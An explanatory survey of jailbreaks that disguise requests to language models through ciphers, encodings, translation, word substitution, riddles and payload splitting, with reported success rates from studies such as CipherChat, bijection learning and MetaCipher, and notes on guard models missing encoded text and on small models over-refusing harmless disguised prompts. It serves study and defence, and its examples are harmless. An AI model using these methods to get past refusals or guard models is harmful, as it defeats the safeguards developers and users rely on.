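# Word games and ciphers as jailbreak techniques for language models

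## Safety training and disguised requests

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. The companies behind chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Users have looked for ways around that training since the first of these systems appeared. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safety training was meant to prevent.

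Some jailbreaks disguise a request and leave the model to work out what it means. The user may write the request in a code such as Base64 or Morse, replace a revealing word with another, or turn the request into a riddle. These methods can succeed because of how developers build a model, which learns to read far more kinds of text than it learns to refuse.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each token from those before it. No one marks the text as good or bad. The model learns whatever helps prediction, including grammar, facts, programming languages, and the odd notations found on web pages and in code files.

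Few developers publish what they train on, but the Allen Institute for AI does so for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and about 7% from program code. Building this base model took over 90% of the total computing.

A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with five more questions, as a web page might, instead of answering it. OpenAI addressed this in its InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by collecting people's comparisons of the model's outputs and training GPT-3 towards the ones they preferred. Developers now often combine two methods, both described in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token,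 but on pairs of a prompt and a good response. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

Safety training uses the same methods on different examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. A preference pair can label the refusal as the chosen answer and the helpful response as the rejected one. Developers also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, since a model trained only on refusals tends to refuse too much. WildJailbreak, a public collection that *AprielGuard* (2025) describes, has over 262,000 prompt-response pairs. It covers harmful and harmless requests, each in a direct form and in an adversarial form that imitates a jailbreak.

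Safety examples are a small share of Olmo 3's training data. The instruction-tuning set for its chat version held 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295, about 5%, came from three safety collections, including WildJailbreak. Not all of those prompts call for a refusal. In preference tuning, the safety share was about 10%. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for all the training after the base model, including safety training, which is less than 1% of the pretraining figure. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) coined the term "mismatched generalisation" for cases where a model's abilities extend to a kind of input that its safety training does not cover.

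*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite a safety or ethical reason from those that cite a lack of ability or information. "I won't help with that" and "I can't read that" both leave the user without an answer, but only the first shows that the model recognised a harmful request.

A model can also give partial help. OpenAI notes in its safety documentation for GPT-5 that developers traditionally trained models either to help fully or to refuse, and describes a move from hard refusals to "safe-completions", answers that help as far as the safety rules allow. Its later overview for GPT-6 Astra accordingly covers both how safely the model responds to unsafe requests and how well it avoids refusing harmless ones, and OpenAI claims gains on both. A jailbreak of such a model is an input that gets it to include the part of the answer it should have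 withheld.

### Guard models

Besides training the main model to be safe, developers can add a guard model, a separate model or classifier that checks inputs, outputs or both. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the guard model screens a request and either passes it on or blocks it and returns a fixed refusal, so blocked requests never reach the main model. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines output checking as deciding whether a response is unsafe given the prompt that led to it.

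Meta's Llama Guard (2023) and WildGuard (2024) are two guard models that recur in the research. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that both are general-purpose language models of about seven billion parameters, retrained as moderators. In *GLiGuard* (2026), Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues built a guard with only 0.3 billion parameters and compared it with guards of 7 to 27 billion. Small guards are fast and inexpensive to run, which is an advantage for a check that may run on every message, but they may be unable to read something that the model they protect reads easily.

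Some checks monitor a model's internal signals instead of its text. OpenAI uses such checks, called activation classifiers, on two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. They operate in sensitive domains and can intervene. From here on, "safeguard" refers to all of these layers, from the refusals learned in safety training to the guards around the model.

### Jailbreaks and disguised requests

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak in terms of two prompts. *P* is a request that the model would refuse, and *P′* is a modified version that the attacker submits in the hope of getting an on-topic response to *P*. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write the modification as a function *T*, so that *P′ = T(P)*, and add a judge that returns true or false. The judge compares the response with *P* and is not given *P′*, because the rewriting may have changed the wording beyond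 recognition. Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *From LLMs to MLLMs*, use a broader definition that also includes tampering with a model's training or with the way it selects its output. The methods discussed here change only the input.

A disguised request is a *P′* that does not state the meaning of *P* openly but from which the reader can recover it. Many papers call it an obfuscated query. The key is the rule or clue for recovering the original.

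Take the question "What time does the library open?" and move every letter one place along the alphabet. The result is "Xibu ujnf epft uif mjcsbsz pqfo?", and the key is to move every letter back by one. Now suppose, absurdly, that a developer has trained a model to refuse all questions about opening hours. The scrambled question will get the opening hours out of that model only on two conditions:

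- The model can recover the meaning.
- The safeguard does not recognise it.

A disguised request works only if the model can decode it and the safeguards fail to recognize it. A model that cannot apply the key may reply that the text looks garbled, or guess at a word or two and answer a different question. If the model recovers the question and its safety training carries over to the scrambled form, it refuses as it would have refused the plain sentence. A guard model that can undo the shift would stop the question even earlier.

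Disguised requests often confused the models in early tests. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear outcomes, which included cases where the model had not understood the request. On 32 harmful prompts disguised with ROT13, which shifts each letter thirteen places, the outcome was unclear 62% of the time for GPT-4 and 91% of the time for Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo had the same trouble with Base64 (91% unclear), which GPT-4 read without difficulty. Its failure to read the disguise protected it, in a sense, but Wei and colleagues expected that protection to weaken as models became more capable. They suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow the ROT13 instructions that GPT-4 could not reliably follow.

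A guard model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it, as Wei and colleagues pointed out. Zhang and colleagues call this problem, in which a guard classifies the surface form of its input rather than the meaning, the decode gap. In their tests, guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests rewritten as program code. One of the five guards, Llama Guard 3, blocked both forms equally often.

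A model can refuse a disguised request without recognising anything harmful in it, which makes a high refusal rate hard to interpret. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested this on four small open models. They sent each one 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, first in plain text and then in homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. In homoglyphs it refused 99% of both. It was reacting to how the prompt looked, but a test with only harmful requests would have rated it very safe. Qwen2.5 7B still distinguished the two fairly well in homoglyphs, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. Mistral 7B refused everything in another disguise, Unicode's bold mathematical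 alphabet, and a separate check showed that it could not read the alphabet at all.

### Attack success rate

Nearly every study of jailbreaks reports an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful:

attack success rate = (requests judged successful) ÷ (requests tested)

The judge may be a person, a set of rules or another language model. If a researcher disguises 200 requests and the judge counts 30 of the replies as successes, the success rate is 15%. The rate would be the same whether the other 170 replies were all refusals, or 20 were refusals and 150 showed that the model hadn't understood the request. The success rate also depends on how the researcher defines and detects success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) stresses.

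A jailbreak's success rate means little without the rate for the same requests in plain words. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) provides this baseline for translation, which is about the mildest way to change a request's wording, since a speaker of the language can still read it. The paper counts a success when the model answers a harmful prompt with unsafe compliance. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct complied with none of 200 harmful requests in the original English, but its average rate for translated versions was 13.7%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. A success rate therefore describes how a particular model responds to a particular kind of input, and is not a fixed property of either.

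Developers also need to test disguised requests, because a model that refuses plain harmful requests may still answer disguised ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven models. Four gave no harmful answers to direct requests, but all seven gave some to disguised requests, a category that in this paper includes ciphers, unusual characters and foreign languages.

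### Neighbouring techniques

Several other attacks often appear in the same studies and exploit different weaknesses.

An optimised suffix is a string of apparent nonsense that the attacker adds to a request. A program tries out token sequences until one makes the model produce an unsafe response; *GUARD-SLM* (2026) cites GCG as an example of this method. The request can remain readable. The suffix has no key and hides no message, so a guard that decodes ciphers would have nothing to decode. Wang and colleagues classify such suffixes as obfuscation, along with inserted spaces and shuffled words. Xu and colleagues put GCG among attacks that exploit a model's internal signals, and ciphers among attacks on specific weaknesses such as poor handling of unusual languages. The narrower grouping by Xu and colleagues fits better here, because a suffix works without the model having to recover a meaning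 from it.

Persuasion also leaves the request readable, but it changes the reasons for granting it. Someone who wanted the forbidden opening hours might claim to be a librarian checking the website for errors. The attack targets the model's judgement about whether to help. In practice, persuasion and disguise can overlap, since a word game may be set in a story that also supplies a pretext for answering.

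In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. If a user asks for a summary of a page and the page contains the line "end your summary with a recipe for soup", a model that adds the recipe has followed an injected instruction, even though nothing in safety training forbids it. In a jailbreak, the person typing usually wants the forbidden answer. OpenAI's documentation for ChatGPT agent describes jailbreaks as prompts that purposely try to get around a model's refusals, which distinguishes them from prompt injection. This distinction is not always observed. *AprielGuard*, for example, describes a dataset from a game in which players tried to jailbreak a model, and calls the winning entries "prompt injections". One message can also combine the techniques, as when someone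 hides an instruction in a web page and writes it in cipher.

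## The kinds of disguise

Researchers have published many disguises and many conflicting ways of sorting them. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *PIAtlas*, compared 44 schemes for classifying attacks on language models and found no two that divided up the construction of an attack in the same way. Disguises differ from one another in several independent respects, so a single list of types soon produces overlaps. Four questions cover most of the differences:

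1. Does the disguise change the characters, particular words, the whole sentence or the task?
2. Does the key come from the model's pretraining, from an explanation in the prompt or from the model's own inference?
3. Does the disguise cover the question, the answer or both?
4. Is there a game or a role around the request?

Some disguises change the task. The model appears to be doing another job, such as completing a computer program, but its output includes the answer to the original question.

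How a guard model can read a disguised message depends on where the key comes from. Base64 and Morse code are public standards, so a guard could decode them before it checks a message. If the user has just invented the code, the guard has to find the explanation in the prompt and apply it. A riddle comes with no stated rule, so the guard has to solve it.

The third question covers response obfuscation, which makes the expected answer look unlike the answers a model saw in safety training. A user might ask for the reply in code, or add unrelated tasks so that the answer is mixed with other material. Wei and colleagues tried Base64 on the question alone, on the answer alone and on both, and found that encoding the question mattered more than encoding the answer.

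### One question in five disguises

The harmless question "How do I bake bread?" shows what each disguise demands of the model.

Moving every letter of "How do I bake bread?" three places along the alphabet gives "Krz gr L ednh euhdg?" To decode it, the model needs the size of the shift, which it may have to find by trial, and must move all fifteen letters back without a mistake. It then has to answer the question, not just report what the message says.

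In a word substitution, the user might say that "paint" will mean "bake" and "clouds" will mean "bread", and then ask "How do I paint clouds?" The question is grammatical English and doesn't look like code. The model has to remember the two definitions and use them instead of the usual meanings. If it loses track of them, it will explain how to paint clouds in a picture.

A riddle gives clues instead of definitions, as in "How do I make the food that comes in loaves and turns into toast?" The model has to infer the missing word. These clues clearly point to bread, but vaguer ones might fit several foods, and a model that guessed cake would give a fluent answer about the wrong food.

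The user can also split the sentence into "How do I ba", "ke bre" and "ad?" and ask the model to join the pieces and answer. Every piece is in plain text, but none contains the word "bake" or "bread". The model has to join them in the right order to recover the question.

A role by itself is not a disguise. A user might ask the model to play a village baker who is explaining to a new apprentice how the shop makes its loaves. The model has nothing to decode and only has to recognize that the baker's speech should contain the recipe. A role becomes part of a disguise if the game also contains a key. In a quiz, for example, the host could describe a food that the contestant must name and then explain how to make.

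### Where the published methods fall

Some methods use only one disguise. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated their requests into other languages. Another method is to cut a request into pieces, which researchers usually call payload splitting.

Other methods combine several disguises. In CipherChat, the user and the model converse in a cipher such as the Caesar shift, and the model plays a cipher expert. A variant called SelfCipher keeps the role but, according to *PUZZLED* (2025), uses only ordinary language. ArtPrompt draws a word as a picture made of typed characters. SATA masks revealing words and has the model recover them through a side task, while the method in *PUZZLED* turns them into word puzzles. ReNeLLM rewords a request and sets it in code, a story or a table. CodeChameleon encodes the request and places it inside a program,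 while DeepInception leaves it readable within a story.

| Method | What changes | Source of the key | Question or answer | Game or role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Characters | Pretraining | Either or both | None |
| Synonyms | Words | Pretraining | Question | None |
| Payload splitting | Words | Prompt | Question | Sometimes a role |
| Translation | Whole sentence | Pretraining | Both | None |
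| CipherChat | Characters | Prompt | Both | Cipher expert |
| SelfCipher | Nothing | None | Neither | Cipher expert |
| ArtPrompt | Words | Prompt and inference | Question | None |
| SATA | Words | Prompt or inference | Question | Side task |
| *PUZZLED* | Words | Inference | Question | Word puzzle |
| ReNeLLM | Sentence and task | Pretraining | Question, sometimes the answer's form | Sometimes a story |
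| CodeChameleon | Sentence and task | Prompt | Mainly the question | Programming task |
| DeepInception | Nothing | None | Neither | Story |

SelfCipher and DeepInception are role games that leave the request readable, so they are not strictly disguises. This section includes them because researchers often test them alongside ciphers. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a paper on defending company chatbots, classifies the Caesar cipher as obfuscation but SelfCipher as a template, even though both come from the same earlier work.

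### How other taxonomies divide the field

Wei and colleagues give examples of obfuscation at three levels. Their character-level examples are ROT13, Morse code and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols. At the word level they list Pig Latin, synonyms and payload splitting. At the level of the whole prompt they list translation and asking the model to invent a disguise that it can read. These levels correspond to the first of the four questions, except that they leave out the task. Wei and colleagues gave the list to illustrate mismatched generalisation, not as a complete classification. Their other examples of mismatched generalisation, which they don't count as obfuscation, include unusual output formats and long runs of unrelated requests.

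A longer list came from the HackAPrompt competition, in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts to try to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a secret despite its instructions. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses the competition and earlier research to identify 29 techniques. Its obfuscation category contains typos, translation, and "syntactic transformation", which includes Base64, ROT13 and Pig Latin. It puts payload splitting and fill-in-the-blank prompts under task deflection, which disguises one task as another, and role-playing under "cognitive hacking". The categories are not exclusive, since the scheme also records when one technique usually forms part of another. They were also difficult to apply. GPT-4, which the organisers used to sort 1,000 prompts, agreed with the organisers' own labels only about 75% of the time.

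Damianakis and Psounis classify prompt injections, but they include methods that began as jailbreaks if attackers also use them for injection. They hold the attacker's request fixed and look at which part of the text around it has changed. This gives six classes, one of which is obfuscation, where an instruction keeps its meaning but loses its plain form. It has eight techniques:

- altered characters
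- encoding, which includes ciphers
- switching language
- fragmentation
- overload, such as filler text or a dense puzzle
- strings with no readable meaning
- rewording
- "surrogate syntax", such as program code in place of prose

Roles and games belong to a separate class, scenario framing, and demands about the reply belong to another, output coercion. A question written in Base64 is therefore obfuscation, a request for an answer in Base64 is output coercion, and a prompt with both gets both labels. The obfuscation class also includes filler text and optimised suffixes, which fall outside the disguised requests discussed here.

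The schemes diverge widely on payload splitting. Wei and colleagues class it as word-level obfuscation, Schulhoff and colleagues class it as task deflection, and *PIAtlas* lists it as a technique within obfuscation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they get past safeguards, and places payload splitting under cognitive overload because it misdirects the model's attention. All four descriptions are reasonable. Some describe what happens to the text, and others describe the supposed effect on the model, which is harder to observe.

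Papers also classify program code and data formats differently. *DecipherGuard* gives code its own category, separate from obfuscation. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that supervise language models, groups requests hidden in data formats such as JSON with ciphers and translations. A success rate for "obfuscation" can thus refer to different attacks in different papers. None of these schemes sorts disguises by where the key comes from, although that determines what a guard must do to read them.

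### Translation as a borderline case

"Come si fa il pane?" is roughly Italian for "How do you make bread?", and no Italian speaker would call it a code. Whether translating a request hides it from a safeguard depends on the language.

Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. They added no other jailbreak. GPT-4 engaged with about 1% of the requests in English and 0.6% in Italian, but with 53% in Zulu, a language with far less text available for training. Yong and colleagues attributed the gap to mismatched generalisation.

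Rarer languages did not always work better. For Hmong and Guarani, about two-thirds of the replies were unclear, and GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the text into English. Translation worked as a disguise mainly for languages that the model read fairly well but that its safety training covered poorly. Those figures come from one old model, and translation had mixed effects on the newer models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested.

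In their taxonomy, Damianakis and Psounis count a request written in another language as obfuscation, however common the language is. They count a request to translate an English text as manipulation of the instruction, because translating is then the task. They count a switch to a dialect of the same language as rewording.

People can also switch languages to make a prompt easier for the model to read. One HackAPrompt challenge inserted a backslash before every character of the contestant's text, which broke English words into single letters and made them hard for the model to process. Schulhoff and colleagues report that contestants got around this by writing in Chinese, where one character can mean as much as an English word or part of one. A classification based only on the finished prompt would group these prompts with the Zulu translations.

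### Pictures, poems, logic and puzzles

ASCII art falls between character-level and word-level disguises. If a user draws BREAD in large letters made of hash signs, the characters are arranged unusually, but they hide a word that the model has to recognise by its shape. *PIAtlas* groups ASCII art with misspellings and look-alike letters. It counts a photograph of the same word as ordinary text delivered by a different route, and its taxonomy doesn't cover routes. A filter that checks only typed words could miss both the drawing and the photograph.

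Verse is a mild disguise at most:

> I've flour and yeast and oven heat;
> how do I make a loaf to eat?

A model can read a question written in verse without a key. Damianakis and Psounis classify such a verse as rewording, a form of obfuscation, because the phrasing may be unlike anything in the examples used to train safeguards. Asking for the answer in verse is instead output coercion. In one test by Wei and colleagues, the prompt also asked for unrelated poems, which served as a distraction.

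Rewriting a request in formal logic changes the notation and may also change the task. The bread question could become "Find every x such that x is a sequence of steps and x ends with a loaf of bread." A reader can treat this as a translation into another language or as a problem to solve. Giarrusso and colleagues take the second view and classify mathematical reformulations as cognitive overload. *PIAtlas* also classifies dense logic puzzles as overload, but treats overload as part of obfuscation.

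Puzzles and games are also hard to separate. Damianakis and Psounis classify a puzzle that buries the request in complexity as obfuscation, and a game that the model can win by complying as scenario framing. The baker's quiz might qualify as both. Giarrusso and colleagues group games with claims that a request is for research, as ways of making the request look innocent.

### Why combinations resist classification

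Attackers usually combine techniques, so Damianakis and Psounis label pieces of a prompt and let the whole prompt carry several labels. Among 4,663 attack templates, nearly all from published benchmarks, the median template combined two classes and three techniques. Over 99% of all the templates counted as instruction manipulation, which helps explain why only 4 of the 252 templates with obfuscation had no other class. But real mixtures are easy to find. For example, one of the combined methods that Wei and colleagues tested gets four technique labels, one for its Base64 question and three for its demands about the reply.

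Even with detailed rules, labellers sometimes disagree about which techniques a prompt uses. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model apply their labels, and one of the two researchers labelled 300 of the same prompts without seeing the model's results. The researcher and the model agreed closely on the six broad classes, but they gave exactly the same set of techniques to only 56% of the prompts.

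A set of labels also omits the order of the layers. Someone could write the bread riddle and then shift all its letters, so the model has to decipher the text before it can start on the riddle. Or they could leave the riddle in English and shift the letters of a single clue. The model could then start on the riddle immediately, and might guess "bread" from the other clues without deciphering that one. Both prompts combine a cipher with a riddle, but a model that is poor at ciphers might fail on the first and answer the second.

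## Encodings and ciphers

Encodings and ciphers were among the first ways researchers disguised requests to chat models. In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted on Twitter that talking to GPT-4 in Morse code was one way to jailbreak it, and systematic tests of other codes followed the same year. The early tests used codes the model had already learned in pretraining. Researchers then explained a cipher in the prompt and held whole conversations in it, and by 2024 they were inventing codes for a single request.

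The success rates from these tests apply to the models of their time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, includes attacks that are several years old. According to its documentation, the models in the original studies may have been more susceptible to these attacks than newer models are, and an attack tuned to one model does not always work on another.

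### Base64 and ROT13

Base64 exists to carry files through systems that accept only text, such as email. It hides nothing from anyone who recognises it. A computer stores an ordinary English character as a number with eight binary digits, or bits. Base64 takes three characters at a time, which gives 24 bits, and cuts them into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 and has its own symbol. Capital letters stand for 0 to 25, small letters for 26 to 51, digits for 52 to 61, and two punctuation marks for the last two numbers. The word "Man" becomes "TWFu":

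| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of each character | 77, 97, 110 |
| The same numbers in bits | 01001101 01100001 01101110 |
| The bits in groups of six | 010011 010110 000101 101110 |
| Number of each group | 19, 22, 5, 46 |
| Base64 symbols | T, W, F, u |

Base64 encodes text in groups of three bytes and adds equals signs at the end if the last group is incomplete. A word's encoding also depends on its position in the text. "Man" on its own becomes "TWFu", but with a space in front it becomes "IE1hbg==", which shares no letters with the first version. A filter that searched for forbidden words in encoded form would need several versions of each word, so it is simpler to decode the message before checking it.

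ROT13 is much easier than Base64 for a person to decode. It shifts each letter 13 places, half the alphabet, so the same shift both encodes and decodes. "How do I bake bread?" becomes "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" GPT-4 nevertheless read Base64 well and ROT13 badly. Wei and colleagues think pretraining data contains enough Base64 for large models to follow instructions in it directly.

Wei and colleagues compared 30 kinds of prompt, including the plain request as a control. Their main set had 32 harmful requests, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of people's deliberate attempts to get harmful output from a model. These requests were a demanding test because the developers had used such examples to inform safety training. Wei and colleagues labelled every reply by hand, since many came back in code or with encoding mistakes. They counted a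 reply as a success if it was on topic, regardless of the quality of its information.

| Disguise | Success on GPT-4 | Success on Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Base64, question and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64, question only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64, answer only | 6% | 3% |
| ROT13 | 16% | 3% |
| Leetspeak | 9% | 0% |
| Vowels removed | 16% | 6% |

Each of the 32 requests accounts for about three percentage points. The two highest Base64 rates correspond to 11 and 12 successes, so those two models did about equally badly.

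Encoding both the question and the answer worked much better than encoding either alone. GPT-4 answered 11 requests with both in Base64, 3 with only the question encoded and 2 with only the answer encoded. For Claude v1.3, the counts were 12, 0 and 1. The two single-sided encodings differed by only one request for each model, and in opposite directions, so these counts don't show whether encoding the question or the answer matters more.

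The form of the answer can matter even after the model has understood the question, because each token of a reply depends partly on those before it. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening helps determine whether the model goes on to refuse, and in Base64 that opening looks nothing like the start of an ordinary refusal.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could rarely read Base64, answered only one of the 32 requests. It also failed on a harmless control question in Base64, which suggests that it couldn't decode the requests and wasn't just refusing them. It was not safer than GPT-4 overall, since role-play prompts worked on it more often.

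The models could also suggest disguises themselves. When Wei and colleagues asked for a way to obscure a request, Claude suggested Base64 and GPT-4 suggested leetspeak in Spanish. Such disguises succeeded on 22% of the requests to GPT-4 and 12% of those to Claude v1.3. Prompts that combined Base64 with other techniques succeeded on between 56% and 94% of requests to GPT-4, so results for Base64 alone understate how vulnerable these models were in 2023.

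A year later, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 50 harmful requests encoded in Base64. The model decoded all 50, but a judge model counted only 10% of the replies as harmful. In ROT13, it decoded 98% of the requests, and the attack succeeded on 24%. A model could therefore read ROT13 sooner than Wei and colleagues had guessed.

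Handa and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that developers had added common encodings to safety training. That is plausible, though they could not inspect the training data. The two studies also used different requests and judges, so their rates of 34% and 10% do not establish a decline.

Other models from 2024 did worse in the same test. Base64 succeeded on 46% of requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash and 44% of those to Llama 3.1 70B. Handa and colleagues also added a sentence to each request that nudged the model towards an answer. With that sentence alone, in plain English, Gemini gave harmful replies to 8% of requests and Llama to 48%, so Base64 made a large difference for Gemini but seems to have added nothing for Llama.

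### Conversation in cipher

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model stays safe when it holds a conversation in code, not just whether it can read a single encoded question. Its system, CipherChat, told the model to act as a cipher expert, explained the cipher and gave a few example exchanges. Without this preparation, models tended to translate the message instead of answering it. A simple program then decoded the model's replies.

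Yuan and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 11 kinds of unsafe request, with 199 of each, in Chinese and English. The English codes included Morse and a Caesar shift of three places. They also included Atbash, which reverses the alphabet so that "bread" becomes "yivzw", and ASCII, the standard numbering of characters, in which "Man" is 77 97 110.

They measured two things. People read 50 replies for each code and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the question. GPT-4, acting as a judge, then decided which replies were unsafe. A comparison with human verdicts on requests about crime put its accuracy at 96.3% on average. The results for that domain, in English, were:

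| Code | Valid, GPT-3.5 | Valid, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Atbash | 0% | 24% | – | – |
| Morse | 0% | 86% | – | 55.3% |
| Caesar | 0% | 94% | – | 73.4% |
| ASCII | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |

A dash means that the model produced hardly any valid replies, so Yuan and colleagues did not report an unsafe rate. GPT-3.5 could not converse in three of the four codes. GPT-4 handled three of them well and gave unsafe answers to more than half of the requests in each. The paper's title refers to this pattern.

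The pattern had exceptions. In a Chinese code that replaced each character with its Unicode number, GPT-4 gave valid replies more often than GPT-3.5 (98% against 72%), but fewer of its replies were unsafe (10.7% against 26.6%). Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the English requests in ASCII, and none of them was unsafe, so its safety training still held in a code it could read. Claude 2 could not converse in the Caesar cipher, and neither could the Llama 2 and Falcon models in the same test.

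The example exchanges in the prompt also contributed to the unsafe replies. They showed a model giving unsafe answers, and a model tends to imitate its examples. The examples had little effect on GPT-4 in plain English, where it gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of the requests, but they had a large effect in cipher. When Yuan and colleagues used harmless examples instead, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 73.4% to 25.6% in the Caesar cipher and from 68.3% to 2.0% in ASCII. The often-quoted 73.4% therefore measures the combined effect of the cipher and the examples. SelfCipher, which kept the role and the examples but left the text readable, had an unsafe rate of 70.9%.

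### Codes invented for the occasion

Yuan and colleagues also made up a cipher by assigning the letters of the alphabet at random, but it did not work, even with more than ten examples in the prompt. They concluded that a model can use a character-level cipher only if the cipher appeared in its pretraining data. If that had remained true, developers could have listed the codes on the internet and trained their models on each one.

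Handa and colleagues examined how well newer models could decode unfamiliar ciphers. They first built CipherBench, a decoding test with no harmful content. It has ten ciphers in three groups: common ones such as Base64 and ROT13, uncommon ones such as spelling each word backwards, and ones they considered new. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash together decoded 44.7% of the sentences in common ciphers, 24.6% in uncommon ciphers and 16.3% in new ones. Base64 was the easiest, at 61.3%.

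The test also included sentences with random letters in place of the original ones. The models' success rate on these was 22.75 percentage points lower on average. Handa and colleagues infer that the models were partly guessing from their knowledge of English. A reader can guess the missing letters in "H_w do I b_ke br_ad?" without decoding them, but has to decode every letter of a string like "Xqv zr".

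One of the new ciphers places 25 letters on a five-by-five grid and names each letter by its square, as in chess notation. "Bread" becomes "b1 c4 e1 a1 d1". The scheme closely resembles the Polybius square, a grid code from ancient Greece, so the models' pretraining data probably included the principle, though the chess labels may have been new. This makes doubtful Handa and colleagues' view that the scheme was probably absent from any model's pretraining data.

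GPT-4o decoded only 42% of the harmful requests in the grid cipher, yet the attack succeeded on 36%. With Base64, it decoded all of the requests, but the attack succeeded on 10%. The grid cipher presumably worked better because safety training had covered it less. The best single ciphers in the study reached a 40% success rate on GPT-4o.

Encoding a request a second time with another cipher raised GPT-4o's highest rate from 40% to 78%. It lowered the highest rate for the other three models, which could rarely decode both layers.

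The lower figures in this study are somewhat uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B decoded none of the Base64 requests in full, but the judge model still counted 16% as successful attacks. Handa and colleagues attribute such cases to partial decoding, since a model can understand a request from a few recovered words. Some may also be errors by the judge, because humans did not fully check its verdicts. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote the requests as harmless questions that kept the alarming words. The highest rate of replies that wrongly treated the question as unsafe was 16%, for Gemini 1.5 Flash with a cipher that substitutes whole words.

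Huang, Li and Tang (2024) showed in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that models could by then learn a random alphabet. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so no two letters share a replacement and anyone who knows the mapping can undo it. If b becomes q, r becomes e, e becomes t, a becomes m and d becomes w, "bread" becomes "qetmw". The replacements can also be numbers.

Huang and colleagues' program chose a random mapping, taught it to the model through worked translations of harmless text, and then sent the request in the new code. It decoded the reply with the same mapping, and another model corrected small spelling mistakes. The researchers checked that this correction did not add content.

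Huang and colleagues could make the code harder by replacing more of the alphabet. When it replaced only a few letters, models usually understood the request and refused it. When it replaced nearly all of them, the weaker models repeated themselves, produced gibberish or gave short, uninformative replies. For most models the attack worked best between these extremes, and stronger models could handle harder codes. The researchers suggest that translating leaves a model with less capacity to recognise harm.

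On 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the method succeeded 86.3% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.1% with GPT-4o. The Claude rate was far higher than a pool of older encodings achieved on the same model. A model judge first picked out the replies that seemed harmful, and people then removed those that were irrelevant, vague or wrong. This made the count stricter than in the study by Handa and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had found that a model judge alone let through many false positives.

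The 86.3% is the share of requests for which at least one of up to 20 attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a new mapping for each attempt. The limit for GPT-4o was 40 attempts. Repeated attempts more than doubled the first-attempt success rate for every model, which would put the first-attempt rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet below about 43%. The prompts were roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens long, so each attempt had a noticeable cost.

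Several differences could explain why Huang and colleagues succeeded when the random alphabet of 2023 had failed. They tested newer models, taught the code differently, and often left part of the alphabet unchanged. Their results suggest that model ability mattered, because the weaker models failed on the harder mappings.

### Automated choice among ciphers

*MetaCipher* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automatically chooses another cipher when one fails. The program encodes only the revealing words and leaves the rest of the request in English, so the target model has less to decode than in the tests by Handa and colleagues. After each failure, a judge model determines whether the target model refused, misread the code or gave an answer too general to be useful. The program uses that verdict to choose the next cipher through reinforcement learning, in which a system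 learns from rewards for its past choices.

Chen and colleagues use a pool of 21 ciphers, none of which they claim to have invented. Some are familiar, such as Morse code, Base64 and the Caesar shift, and others are closer to puzzles, such as anagrams and verbal clues.

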